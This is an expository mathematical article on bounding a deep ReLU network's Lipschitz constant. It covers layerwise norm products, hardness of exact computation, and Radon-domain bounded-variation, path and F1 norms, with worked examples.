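# Bounding a deep network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layerwise norms

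## Background on Lipschitz constants, layers and norms

A neural network is a function composed of simpler ones, each taking the previous one's output as its input. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest $C$ such that the output never moves more than $C$ times as far as the input, so it measures how sharply the output can change when the input changes a little. This constant is generally infeasible to compute exactly for large networks. Bounding the constant of each simpler function and multiplying these bounds takes little computation. It gives the product bound, which is never smaller than the true constant but may be much larger.

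Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, list the main uses of bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can change a classifier's prediction, and a proven bound on the constant limits the effect of such changes. Learning theorists also use the constant to bound how much worse a network performs on unseen data than on its training data. Some training methods require the constant to stay bounded throughout training. The standard example is the Wasserstein GAN, in which an image generator learns from a second network that must meet this requirement.

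### The definition and its dependence on norms

Distances in the definition require a norm on the inputs and a norm on the outputs, and the two need not be the same. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the constant of a function $f$ in the general form

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha},$$

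where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ label the input and output norms. If the supremum is finite, $f$ is Lipschitz. Three norms cover most of the literature: the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates), the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and the ∞-norm (the largest absolute value).

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used for its inputs and outputs. For example, if the input of $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+x_2,\; x_1+x_2)$ changes by $(h_1,h_2)$, both output coordinates change by $h_1+h_2$. With the 1-norm on inputs and the ∞-norm on outputs, the constant is 1, because $|h_1+h_2| \le |h_1|+|h_2|$. With the two norms swapped, the constant is 4, attained by the input change $(1,1)$, which has ∞-norm 1 and produces the output change $(2,2)$, which has 1-norm 4. With the Euclidean norm on both sides, the constant is 2.

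The Lipschitz constant of a function can depend heavily on the choice of norms when the input has many dimensions. For example, the sum of $d$ coordinates has constant 1 for the 1-norm on inputs and constant $d$ for the ∞-norm, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. A Lipschitz constant is therefore not very informative unless its norms are stated.

### Matrices

For a linear map $x \mapsto Ax$ the output change is $A(x-y)$, so only the difference of the inputs matters, and the Lipschitz constant is the operator norm

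$$\|A\|_{\alpha\to\beta} = \max_{\|v\|_\alpha \le 1} \|Av\|_\beta .$$

Adding a constant vector, as in $x \mapsto Ax+b$, changes nothing, since $b$ cancels in the difference. When both sides use the same norm, there is a formula for each of the three common cases. Here they are for

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Norm on both sides | Operator norm | Value for $A$ | An input direction that attains it |
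| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-norm | largest column sum of absolute values | 7 | $(1,0)$ |
| 2-norm | largest singular value | $3\sqrt5 \approx 6.71$ | $(1,1)$ |
| ∞-norm | largest row sum of absolute values | 9 | $(1,1)$ |

The column rule holds because $Av$ is a combination of the columns of $A$ with weights $v_j$. When the absolute weights sum to at most 1, $\|Av\|_1$ is largest if all the weight is on the column with the largest absolute sum. The row rule holds because each coordinate of $Av$ is a row of $A$ times $v$. When each $|v_j|$ is at most 1, $\|Av\|_\infty$ is largest if every $v_j$ is $\pm 1$, with signs matching the entries of the row with the largest absolute sum. The spectral norm (the norm induced by the 2-norm) is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. In the example, $A^\top A$ has 25 on the diagonal and 20 off it, so its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, and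 the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} = 3\sqrt5$.

### From matrices to curved and kinked functions

Near a point $x$ where $f$ is differentiable, $f$ behaves like a linear map whose matrix is the Jacobian $D_xf$, the table of partial derivatives. This suggests that the Lipschitz constant should be the largest operator norm the Jacobian ever takes. For a Lipschitz function that is correct. Rademacher's theorem guarantees that such a function is differentiable almost everywhere (everywhere except on a set of volume zero), and then

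$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) = \sup_x \|D_xf\|,$$

with the supremum over the points where the Jacobian exists. Scaman and Virmaux state this for the Euclidean norm, and Jordan and Dimakis prove a version for arbitrary norms.

The formula requires the assumption that $f$ is already Lipschitz, which is easy to omit by accident. A step function has derivative zero everywhere except at the jump, but no finite $C$ works for it. Continuity is not enough either, because the Cantor function is continuous and has derivative zero almost everywhere, but increases from 0 to 1.

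Most of the networks below use the activation function ReLU, $\rho(t) = \max(0,t)$, and for them the formula has an elementary proof. Such a network is continuous and piecewise linear: the input space splits into finitely many regions, and on each region the network is a linear map plus a constant. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give the argument for a single output. Draw the straight segment from $x$ to $y$ and cut it wherever it crosses from one region into another. On each part the output changes by at most the steepest slope times the length of that part, and the lengths add up to $\|x-y\|$. So the constant is at most the steepest slope. It is also at least that, as one sees by moving a short way in the steepest direction inside the steepest region. (For one output, "slope" means the size of the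 gradient in the dual norm: the ∞-norm if inputs use the 1-norm, the 1-norm if they use the ∞-norm, and the 2-norm if they use the 2-norm.)

Software can return the wrong Jacobian for a ReLU network. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as $2x - \rho(x) + \rho(-x)$, where $\rho$ is ReLU. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at the origin because it sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. They also prove that the parameter settings for which this can happen form a set of measure zero.

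### Constants multiply under composition

Suppose $f$ feeds into $g$, and the norm on the outputs of $f$ is the same as the norm on the inputs of $g$. Then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \;\le\; \operatorname{Lip}(g)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|$$
$$\le\; \operatorname{Lip}(g)\operatorname{Lip}(f)\,\|x-y\| .$$

This completes the proof, and repeating the argument extends the rule to a chain of any length. The product is an upper bound and can be much larger than the composition's actual Lipschitz constant. For example, let $f(x) = \max(0,x)$ and $g(t) = \max(0,-t)$. Each has constant 1, so the product is 1, but $g(f(x))$ is zero for every $x$ because $f$ never outputs a negative number and $g$ is nonzero only for negative inputs.

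### Networks, layers and blocks

A feedforward ReLU network alternates matrices with the activation:

$$f(x) = W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\,\rho(\cdots \rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K .$$

The $W_k$ are weight matrices, the $b_k$ are vectors called biases, and the activation $\rho$ acts on each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of an activation's output is a neuron, and the groups of neurons between input and output are the hidden layers. A network with $K$ matrices has $K-1$ hidden layers.

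One natural way to cut this chain is into layers, where a layer is a matrix followed by its activation. Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, work with this cut. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1 in all three norms, and the composition rule gives

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \le \|W_K\|\,\|W_{K-1}\|\cdots\|W_1\| .$$

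The product of spectral norms is the oldest form of the bound. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which also made adversarial examples widely known.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) recompute the constants of other common activations in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and correct several published values. The sigmoid has constant 1/4, not the 1 that Scaman and Virmaux gave. GELU has a constant of about 1.13, so ten GELU layers multiply the bound by about 3.4. Standard dot-product self-attention, the core of the transformers behind large language models, has no finite constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. The product bound for a transformer is therefore infinite unless one restricts the inputs or changes the attention mechanism.

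Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, cut the chain in different places. Their unit is a complete network with one hidden layer,

$$x \mapsto V\rho(Wx-b)+Cx+c,$$

which holds two weight matrices, $W$ going into the neurons and $V$ coming out, plus a "skip connection" $Cx$ that carries the input past the neurons. They call this unit a layer as well. The word *block* avoids the clash. One block feeds the next with no activation at the joint, so the matrices on either side of the joint merge. Without biases and skip connections, two blocks in a row compute

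$$V_2\,\rho\big(W_2V_1\,\rho(W_1x)\big),$$

which is an ordinary network with the three weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2V_1$ and $V_2$. A chain of $L$ blocks is thus a network with $L$ hidden layers in which every inner weight matrix comes as a product of two factors.

Where we cut the network into layers or blocks changes the bound but not the function. Suppose $V_1$ has nonzero outputs only in coordinates that $W_2$ multiplies by zero. Then $W_2V_1 = 0$, so the product over layers is zero, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant. But the two blocks can each have a large constant, which makes the product over blocks large. One can also factor a given weight matrix in many ways, so the same trained network has many block cuts with different norms. Blocks are attractive because each is a one-hidden-layer network, a function that mathematicians can measure directly with norms of the bounded-variation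 type, which track how much its slope changes.

### Rescaling neurons

ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\rho(\lambda t) = \lambda\rho(t)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$. A single neuron contributes $v\,\rho(w^\top x - b)$ to the output of its block. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by some $\lambda > 0$ and dividing $v$ by $\lambda$ leaves this contribution unchanged. For example, $w=(3,4)$, $b=5$, $v=2$ describes the same neuron as $w=(0.6,0.8)$, $b=1$, $v=10$. Parhi and Nowak use this freedom to give every $w$ length 1. The individual sizes of $v$ and $w$ therefore carry no information about the function, but the product $|v|\,\|w\|_2$ does.

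The product of spectral norms can change when neurons are rescaled, even if the function stays the same. For example, $f(x_1,x_2) = \rho(x_1)+\rho(x_2)$ can be written with $W_1$ the identity matrix and $W_2 = (1\;\;1)$. The spectral norms are 1 and $\sqrt2$, and their product, about 1.41, is the exact Euclidean constant. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 gives $W_1$ diagonal entries 10 and 1, and makes $W_2 = (0.1\;\;1)$. The function is unchanged, but the product rises to about 10.05. The sum of $|v|\,\|w\|_2$ over the two neurons is 2 in both versions. A large product of spectral norms may therefore reflect poorly scaled weights more than the network's sensitivity to its input.

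### Why nobody computes the exact constant

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is its steepest slope, so one could compute it by visiting every linear region and taking the maximum. For a network with $\ell$ weight matrices, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, Froese and colleagues put the number of regions at order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. Visiting them all is manageable for two inputs but infeasible for an image.

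Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with two weight matrices and a single output. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Their proof uses networks of the form $f(x) = \sum_k \rho(a_k^\top x)$. At any input some neurons are active and the others output zero, and the gradient is the sum of the vectors $a_k$ of the active neurons. If the $a_k$ are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the subset of the $a_k$ with the longest sum. With $n$ vectors there are $2^n$ subsets, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

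Later work showed that computing the constant remains hard in most of the obvious variants of the problem. Froese and colleagues extended the hardness result to every $p$-norm. The problem is also hard for deep networks with only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) contains a construction in which each small interval of the input line represents one true/false assignment to the variables of a logical formula, and the steepness on that interval is proportional to the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. Finding the steepest slope therefore solves MAX-2SAT, which is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of 22/21. Some special cases are tractable. For example, Froese and colleagues can compute the constant for the 1-norm in polynomial time if all weights after the first matrix are non-negative.

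Some stronger claims in this literature have recently lost their support. Froese and colleagues also argued that visiting all the regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A much faster method for computing Lipschitz constants may therefore exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one. The new algorithm solves SAT problems with clauses of fixed length, and translating another problem into that form can add so many variables that the speedup disappears. The NP-hardness results still hold because they never used the hypothesis.

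Approximating the Lipschitz constant is no easier than computing it exactly once a network has three weight matrices. Take a two-matrix network $g$ without biases and add one more ReLU, giving $\rho(g(x))$. This function is zero at the origin, so its Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when $g$ is never positive, and deciding whether $g$ is ever positive is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues point out that an estimate within any fixed factor would decide this, because it must be zero exactly when the Lipschitz constant is zero.

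That leaves lower and upper bounds. Sampling inputs and recording the steepest slope found gives a lower bound, but there may be a steeper slope elsewhere, so a guarantee needs an upper bound. Unless P equals NP, every upper bound computable in polynomial time, including the product bound, can overshoot the Lipschitz constant by an arbitrarily large factor.

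## Bounding a single block with a bounded-variation norm

In the simplest case, a block has one input and one output, so it is a function on the real line. The total variation of such a function is the total distance its value travels, up and down, as the input runs along the line. Bounding the total variation of the function's slope ensures a finite Lipschitz constant, because a slope that changes by a finite total amount can't become arbitrarily steep. Bounding the total variation of the function itself is not enough, since the step from 0 to 1 has total variation 1 and no finite Lipschitz constant. Nor does a finite Lipschitz constant imply finite total variation, since $f(x)=x$ has constant 1 and infinite total variation.

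### The second-order norm in one dimension

The second-order total variation of $f$ is

$$\operatorname{TV}^2(f) = \|D^2 f\|_{\mathcal M},$$

where $D^2f$ is the second derivative and $\|\cdot\|_{\mathcal M}$ is its total absolute mass. Where $f$ is smooth this is the integral of $|f''|$, and each kink adds the absolute change of slope there. A piecewise-linear function with slopes 0, 3 and −1, for example, has $\operatorname{TV}^2 = 3+4 = 7$. The second derivative here is a generalised one, in which a kink appears as a spike whose mass is the change of slope. This detail matters for the step function: in the generalised sense its slope has an infinitely tall spike at the jump, so its second-order total variation is infinite.

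$\operatorname{TV}^2$ alone still doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant, because it is zero on every straight line, including $f(x)=1000x$. (A measure of size that can be zero on nonzero functions is a seminorm.) Aziznejad and colleagues therefore add two terms, which determine the straight-line part because two values fix a line:

$$\|f\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2} = \operatorname{TV}^2(f) + |f(0)| + |f(1)| .$$

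They prove that this norm bounds the Lipschitz constant by writing $f$ as a straight line plus a weighted sum of kinked functions, each with slope at most 1. There is also a shorter argument. The average slope of $f$ between 0 and 1 is $f(1)-f(0)$. The slopes at any two points differ by at most $\operatorname{TV}^2(f)$, so the slope at any point differs from that average by at most $\operatorname{TV}^2(f)$. Hence

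$$|f'(x)| \le |f(1)-f(0)| + \operatorname{TV}^2(f) \le \|f\|_{\mathrm{BV}^2}.$$

A function with finite $\operatorname{TV}^2$ is the integral of its slope, so a bound on the slope is a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The table gives the norm for three common activations and for two shifted copies of ReLU. Soft-thresholding sends inputs between −1/2 and 1/2 to zero and moves all others towards zero by 1/2.

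| Function | $\operatorname{TV}^2$ | Size at 0 | Size at 1 | BV2 norm | True constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, $\rho(x)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute value | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Soft-thresholding | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $\rho(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\rho(x+9)$ | 1 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

The bound is exact for $\rho(x-1)$, so no smaller multiple of the norm would work in general. But it is 20 times too large for $\rho(x+9)$, which is the same function moved ten units to the left, because the terms $|f(0)|$ and $|f(1)|$ depend on the function's height as well as its steepness. The proof only needs $|f(1)-f(0)|$, and replacing the two terms with it would reduce the factor from 20 to 2.

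### Many inputs: kinks across hyperplanes

With $d$ inputs, a neuron $v\,\rho(w^\top x-b)$ with $\|w\|_2=1$ is flat on one side of the hyperplane $w^\top x=b$ and has slope $|v|$ on the other. A natural generalisation of $\operatorname{TV}^2$ would add up the slope changes across all hyperplanes, counting each hyperplane once. Integrating the size of the second derivatives over the whole space would instead give infinity even for a single neuron, because its kink runs along an entire hyperplane.

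The Radon transform makes this possible. It replaces a function of points by a function of hyperplanes, labelling each hyperplane by a unit direction $\gamma$ and an offset $t$:

$$\mathscr R f(\gamma,t) = \int_{\{x:\,\gamma^\top x = t\}} f(x)\,ds(x).$$

In two dimensions these are integrals along lines, which is what the X-rays in a CT scanner measure.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, show how the transform picks out individual neurons. Suppose $f$ is a mixture of infinitely many neurons, with density $\alpha(w,b)$ over directions and biases. Add up the second partial derivatives of $f$ at a point $x$. The result is the integral of $\alpha(w,w^\top x)$ over all directions $w$, which is the total weight of the neurons whose hyperplanes pass through $x$. A known inversion formula, closely related to the one that turns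 CT measurements into an image, then recovers $\alpha$ from these totals. The total absolute mass of $\alpha$ measures how much kink $f$ contains. (One has to split each neuron's weight evenly between $(w,b)$ and $(-w,-b)$, since both label the same hyperplane.)

Parhi and Nowak write the resulting quantity as

$$\mathscr R\mathrm{TV}^2(f) = c_d\,\big\|\partial_t^2\,\Lambda^{d-1}\,\mathscr R f\big\|_{\mathcal M},\qquad c_d = \frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}} .$$

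Read from right to left, the formula integrates $f$ over hyperplanes, applies the filter $\Lambda^{d-1} = (-\partial_t^2)^{(d-1)/2}$ to undo the resulting blur, differentiates twice in the offset, and adds up the absolute mass over all directions and offsets. A ReLU network usually grows without limit, so its integrals over hyperplanes diverge. The formula is then shorthand for a definition that tests $f$ against smooth functions. When $f$ has one input, a hyperplane is a single point and the quantity reduces to $\operatorname{TV}^2$.

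As before, the seminorm is zero on affine functions, meaning linear functions plus a constant. An affine function of $d$ inputs has $d+1$ coefficients, so Parhi and Nowak add $d+1$ terms to get the Radon-domain BV2 norm:

$$\|f\|_{\mathscr R\mathrm{BV}^2} = \mathscr R\mathrm{TV}^2(f) + |f(0)| + \sum_{k=1}^d |f(e_k)-f(0)| ,$$

where $e_k$ is the point with a 1 in coordinate $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

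This looks hard to compute, but for a block with finitely many neurons the main term is simple. If

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K v_k\,\rho(w_k^\top x-b_k)+c^\top x+c_0,$$

then

$$\mathscr R\mathrm{TV}^2(f) = \sum_{k=1}^K |v_k|\,\|w_k\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the path norm of the block. The formula holds because each neuron contributes a spike at its own direction and offset, and spikes in different places cannot cancel.

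However, neurons that share a hyperplane can cancel. For example, $\rho(t)-\rho(-t)=t$ has path norm 2 but no kink, so its seminorm is zero. The formula therefore requires all the hyperplanes to be different. Ongie and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and Parhi and Nowak (2021) state it in a footnote in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*. When the condition fails, the path norm is still an upper bound on the seminorm, but it may be loose.

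### Proof that the norm bounds the Lipschitz constant

Parhi and Nowak prove that, for a function with one output,

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|f\|_{\mathscr R\mathrm{BV}^2}\,\|x-y\|_1 .$$

Their proof follows the same plan as the one-dimensional proof of Aziznejad and colleagues. It starts from the fact that every function with a finite norm has the form

$$f(x) = \int g_{w,b}(x)\,du(w,b) + c^\top x + c_0 ,$$

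where $u$ assigns a positive or negative weight to each hyperplane. The building block $g_{w,b}$ is $\tfrac12|w^\top x-b|$ minus the affine function that agrees with it at the points $0,e_1,\dots,e_d$. (Using half the absolute value instead of ReLU changes only the affine part, since $\rho(t)=\tfrac12|t|+\tfrac12t$.) Every $g_{w,b}$ is zero at those $d+1$ points, which forces $c_0=f(0)$ and $c_k=f(e_k)-f(0)$. So the norm of $f$ is exactly $\|u\|_{\mathcal M}+\|c\|_1+|c_0|$.

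It remains to bound how fast each piece can change:

- The term $\tfrac12|w^\top x-b|$ changes by at most $\tfrac12|w^\top(x-y)|$, which is at most $\tfrac12\|w\|_\infty\|x-y\|_1$.
- The affine function subtracted from it has coefficients $\tfrac12(|w_k-b|-|b|)$. Each has size at most $\tfrac12|w_k|$, so this function also changes by at most $\tfrac12\|w\|_\infty\|x-y\|_1$.
- Together, $g_{w,b}$ changes by at most $\|w\|_\infty\|x-y\|_1$. This is at most $\|x-y\|_1$, because $w$ has Euclidean length 1 and so no coordinate larger than 1.
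- The linear part $c^\top x$ changes by at most $\|c\|_\infty\|x-y\|_1$, which is at most $\|c\|_1\|x-y\|_1$.

Integrating the bound on $g_{w,b}$ against $|u|$ and adding the linear part gives $(\|u\|_{\mathcal M}+\|c\|_1)\|x-y\|_1$, and adding $|c_0|$ can only make the bound larger.

For a block with $D$ outputs, Parhi and Nowak define the norm as the sum of the norms of the outputs. The proof then takes one more line:

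$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_1 = \sum_{m=1}^D |f_m(x)-f_m(y)|$$
$$\le \Big(\sum_{m=1}^D \|f_m\|_{\mathscr R\mathrm{BV}^2}\Big)\|x-y\|_1 .$$

For a finite network, the main term of this norm is $\sum_k \|v_k\|_1\|w_k\|_2$, where $v_k$ is now the vector of weights from neuron $k$ to the outputs.

Parhi and Nowak remark that these bounds are far from the tightest possible. Two steps in the proof can loosen them. Replacing $\|c\|_\infty$ by $\|c\|_1$ can increase the bound by a factor of $d$. For example, the sum of $d$ coordinates has Lipschitz constant 1 for the 1-norm but a Radon-domain BV2 norm of $d$. Replacing $\|w\|_\infty$ by 1 can increase the bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$, when the entries of $w$ all have the same magnitude.

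The same norm bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, by the same steps with Euclidean lengths, but it does not bound the constant for the ∞-norm. For example, the function $f(x)=\rho(w^\top x-5)$, with every coordinate of $w$ equal to $1/\sqrt d$, is zero at $0$ and at every $e_k$, so its norm is 1. Changing every input coordinate by the same small amount $h$ changes the output by $\sqrt d\,h$ wherever the neuron is active, so the ∞-norm constant is $\sqrt d$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A guarantee against small changes to every pixel at once therefore requires converting the bound or using a different one.

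### A direct proof for finite networks

For a block with finitely many neurons, none of this machinery is necessary. Since ReLU never increases distances, neuron $k$ changes the output by at most $\|v_k\|\,|w_k^\top(x-y)|$. Adding up the neurons and the skip connection $Cx$ gives, for Euclidean distances,

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \le \sum_{k=1}^K \|v_k\|_2\|w_k\|_2 + \|C\|_2 ,$$

where $\|C\|_2$ is the spectral norm. Biases play no part, and it makes no difference whether neurons share hyperplanes. Other distances only require changing the norms to match. For the 1-norm on both sides the sum becomes $\sum_k\|v_k\|_1\|w_k\|_\infty$, and for the ∞-norm on both sides it becomes $\sum_k\|v_k\|_\infty\|w_k\|_1$, with the corresponding operator norm of $C$ in each case.

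One can do better by splitting ReLU into $\tfrac12|t|+\tfrac12t$, as Ongie and colleagues do in their own Lipschitz proof. The absolute values contribute half the path norm. The linear halves join the skip connection, where they may partly cancel:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K\|v_k\|_2\|w_k\|_2 + \Big\|C+\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K v_kw_k^\top\Big\|_2 .$$

For the absolute value, written as $\rho(x)+\rho(-x)$, the linear halves cancel completely and the bound is exactly 1, whereas the BV2 norm gave 3. The new bound is also exact for ReLU, wherever its kink lies. For soft-thresholding it gives 2, which is larger than the true Lipschitz constant.

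For a block with well-scaled weights, the path norm never gives a better Euclidean bound than the product of the spectral norms of the two weight matrices. Rescaling each neuron so that $\|v_k\|_2=\|w_k\|_2$ leaves the function unchanged and makes the sum of squared entries of each matrix, $V$ and $W$, equal to the path norm. A spectral norm is at most the square root of the sum of squared entries, so $\|V\|_2\|W\|_2$ is at most the path norm. The path norm can be much larger. For $\rho(x_1)+\dots+\rho(x_n)$ it is $n$, while the product of the spectral norms is $\sqrt n$, the true constant. But the path norm does not depend on how the weights are scaled, and it has a version (the seminorm) that depends only on the function and makes sense even for infinitely many neurons.

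### What the related norms include

Several norms in this literature measure nearly the same thing, and differ mainly in how they treat biases and the affine part.

The R-norm of Ongie and colleagues is the seminorm $\mathscr R\mathrm{TV}^2$ under another name. It measures only the function's kinks, so shifting or rotating the function does not change it. It is zero on affine functions, so a Lipschitz bound also needs a term for the linear part. Ongie and colleagues obtain the R-norm by allowing the network one linear unit without penalty. Without that unit, the network has to represent straight lines with neurons, as in $x=\rho(x)-\rho(-x)$, and the penalty for $f(x)=x$ is then 2.

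The F1-norm counts biases as well. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, define it through unit-size neurons $x\mapsto v\,\rho(w^\top x+b)$ with $\|v\|_2^2=\|w\|_2^2+b^2=1$. The F1-norm of $f$ is the smallest $s$ for which $f/s$ is a weighted average of such neurons. For a finite network this gives

$$\|f\|_{F_1}\le\sum_{k=1}^K\|v_k\|_2\sqrt{\|w_k\|_2^2+b_k^2}.$$

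The Lipschitz bound is also easiest to prove for the F1-norm. Each unit-size neuron has Euclidean Lipschitz constant at most 1, and so does any average of such neurons, which gives $\operatorname{Lip}(f)\le\|f\|_{F_1}$.

Here are the three norms for four functions on the whole real line.

| Function | R-norm | Radon-domain BV2 norm | F1-norm | True constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\rho(x-9)$ | 1 | 1 | 9.06 | 1 |
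| $\rho(x+9)$ | 1 | 11 | 9.06 | 1 |
| $5x$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| the constant 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The second row has 11 here and 20 in the earlier table because Parhi and Nowak use $|f(1)-f(0)|$ where Aziznejad and colleagues use $|f(1)|$. The R-norm of $5x$ is zero, so a penalty or bound that uses only the R-norm ignores the skip connection.

The differences shrink on a bounded region. In their near-minimax paper, Parhi and Nowak prove that the variation norm, a close relative of the F1-norm, is equivalent to the Radon-domain BV2 norm on the unit ball, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. But that constant can grow with the number of inputs. For example, the sum of $d$ coordinates has Radon-domain BV2 norm $d$ on the ball but variation norm at most $\sqrt d$.

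"Barron norm" is an ambiguous name. Some papers use it for a relative of the F1-norm. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, use it for a norm built from the Fourier transform $\hat f$, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies $\omega$:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B^s}=\int(1+|\omega|)^s\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

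On a bounded region, the Barron norm with $s=2$ is at least a constant times the variation norm, so a function with a small Barron norm also has a small variation norm. But this Barron norm is not useful for measuring a trained ReLU block. It is finite only if the function's second derivatives are continuous, so it is infinite for any function with a kink inside the region.

### Gentle functions with enormous norms

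All of these bounds are upper bounds, so a small norm guarantees a small Lipschitz constant, but the Lipschitz constant can also be small when the norm is large.

Jacot and colleagues give a zig-zag function as an example. For a whole number $a$, let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest multiple of $1/a$, on the interval from 0 to 1. Its slope alternates between 1 and −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every $a$. But it has $2a-1$ kinks, each with a slope change of 2, so its second-order total variation (the BV2 norm) is $4a-2$. For $a=100$ this norm is 398, although the function never rises above 0.005. Jacot and colleagues point out that the F1-norm also grows at least in proportion to $a$, since every rise or fall needs its own neuron.

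If a block has one output and $K$ neurons, all with different hyperplanes, its path norm is at most $2K$ times its Euclidean Lipschitz constant. When the input crosses the hyperplane of neuron $k$, the gradient changes by $v_kw_k$, so its length is at least $\tfrac12|v_k|\|w_k\|_2$ on one side or the other. The constant is therefore at least half the largest term of the path norm, and the bound follows because the path norm is a sum of $K$ terms. The zig-zag, written with a skip connection and $2a-1$ neurons, reaches this bound exactly. The guarantee is weak for a wide block, where $K$ may be in the thousands.

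The gap can be infinite when a function has infinitely many kinks. Aziznejad and colleagues mention $x\sin(\log x)$ for positive $x$, extended by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$, but its slope oscillates infinitely often near zero, so its second-order total variation is infinite.

More inputs make the problem worse, even for functions that don't oscillate. The smooth bump $(1-\|x\|_2^2)^2$ inside the unit ball, and zero outside, has a Euclidean constant of about 1.54 in any dimension. With three inputs, a formula of Ongie and colleagues gives an R-norm of about 46.3, roughly 30 times the constant. With five inputs, the R-norm is infinite. They show that for an odd number of inputs $d\ge3$, the bump $(1-\|x\|_2^2)^k$ has a finite R-norm only if $k\ge(d+1)/2$, so the bump must be smoother in higher dimensions. If a function varies in only one direction, so that $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$ with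 $\|w\|_2=1$, its seminorm is $\operatorname{TV}^2(g)$ for any number of inputs.

Piecewise-linear functions can also have infinite norms. Ongie and colleagues give the example of the pyramid $\rho(1-\|x\|_1)$ with two or more inputs, which has finitely many flat faces and Lipschitz constant 1 for the 1-norm, but an infinite R-norm. The kinks of a one-hidden-layer network run along whole hyperplanes, whereas the pyramid's edges stop at its base, and no mixture of neurons with finite total weight reproduces that. Two hidden layers can represent the pyramid exactly. The first block computes $\|x\|_1$, the second applies $t\mapsto\rho(1-t)$, and both have finite norms. Treating a deep network as a chain of blocks can therefore be necessary, because the whole function may have no finite single-block norm.

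### Blocks with many outputs

Parhi and Nowak's norm for several outputs adds up the norms of the individual outputs, and so ignores whether the outputs use the same neurons. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, replace it with a norm that treats each neuron's output weights as one vector. For a finite block whose neurons have different input weights, the two compare as follows, leaving aside biases and affine terms:

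$$\sum_{k=1}^K\|v_k\|_1\|w_k\|_2 \quad\text{(Parhi and Nowak)},$$
$$\sum_{k=1}^K\|v_k\|_2\|w_k\|_2 \quad\text{(Shenouda and colleagues)}.$$

Shenouda and colleagues count the bias as part of $w_k$ for convenience, so their norm for ReLU is the same as the F1-norm above. They say their results also hold when the norm leaves out biases. They chose the second form because weight decay penalises it.

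For a neuron with $\|w\|_2=1$ that feeds ten outputs with weight 1 each, the first sum gives 10 and the second gives $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The second sum is never larger than the first, and with $D$ outputs it can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt D$.

The change also affects which networks have a small norm. Suppose two neurons have the same $w$, of length 1, and one feeds only the first output while the other feeds only the second, each with weight 1. Merging them into one neuron that feeds both outputs leaves the function unchanged. The merger keeps the first sum at 2 but lowers the second from 2 to $\sqrt2$. Shenouda and colleagues prove that sharing neurons can also help when the input weights are only close. If two neurons feed separate sets of outputs and their input weights are close enough, replacing one by the other strictly lowers the sum of the training loss and the penalty.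 How close they must be depends on the data and the strength of the penalty. The older norm does not favor sharing in this way. Parhi and Nowak show that some function of least norm through any given data points has a representation in which every neuron feeds just one output.

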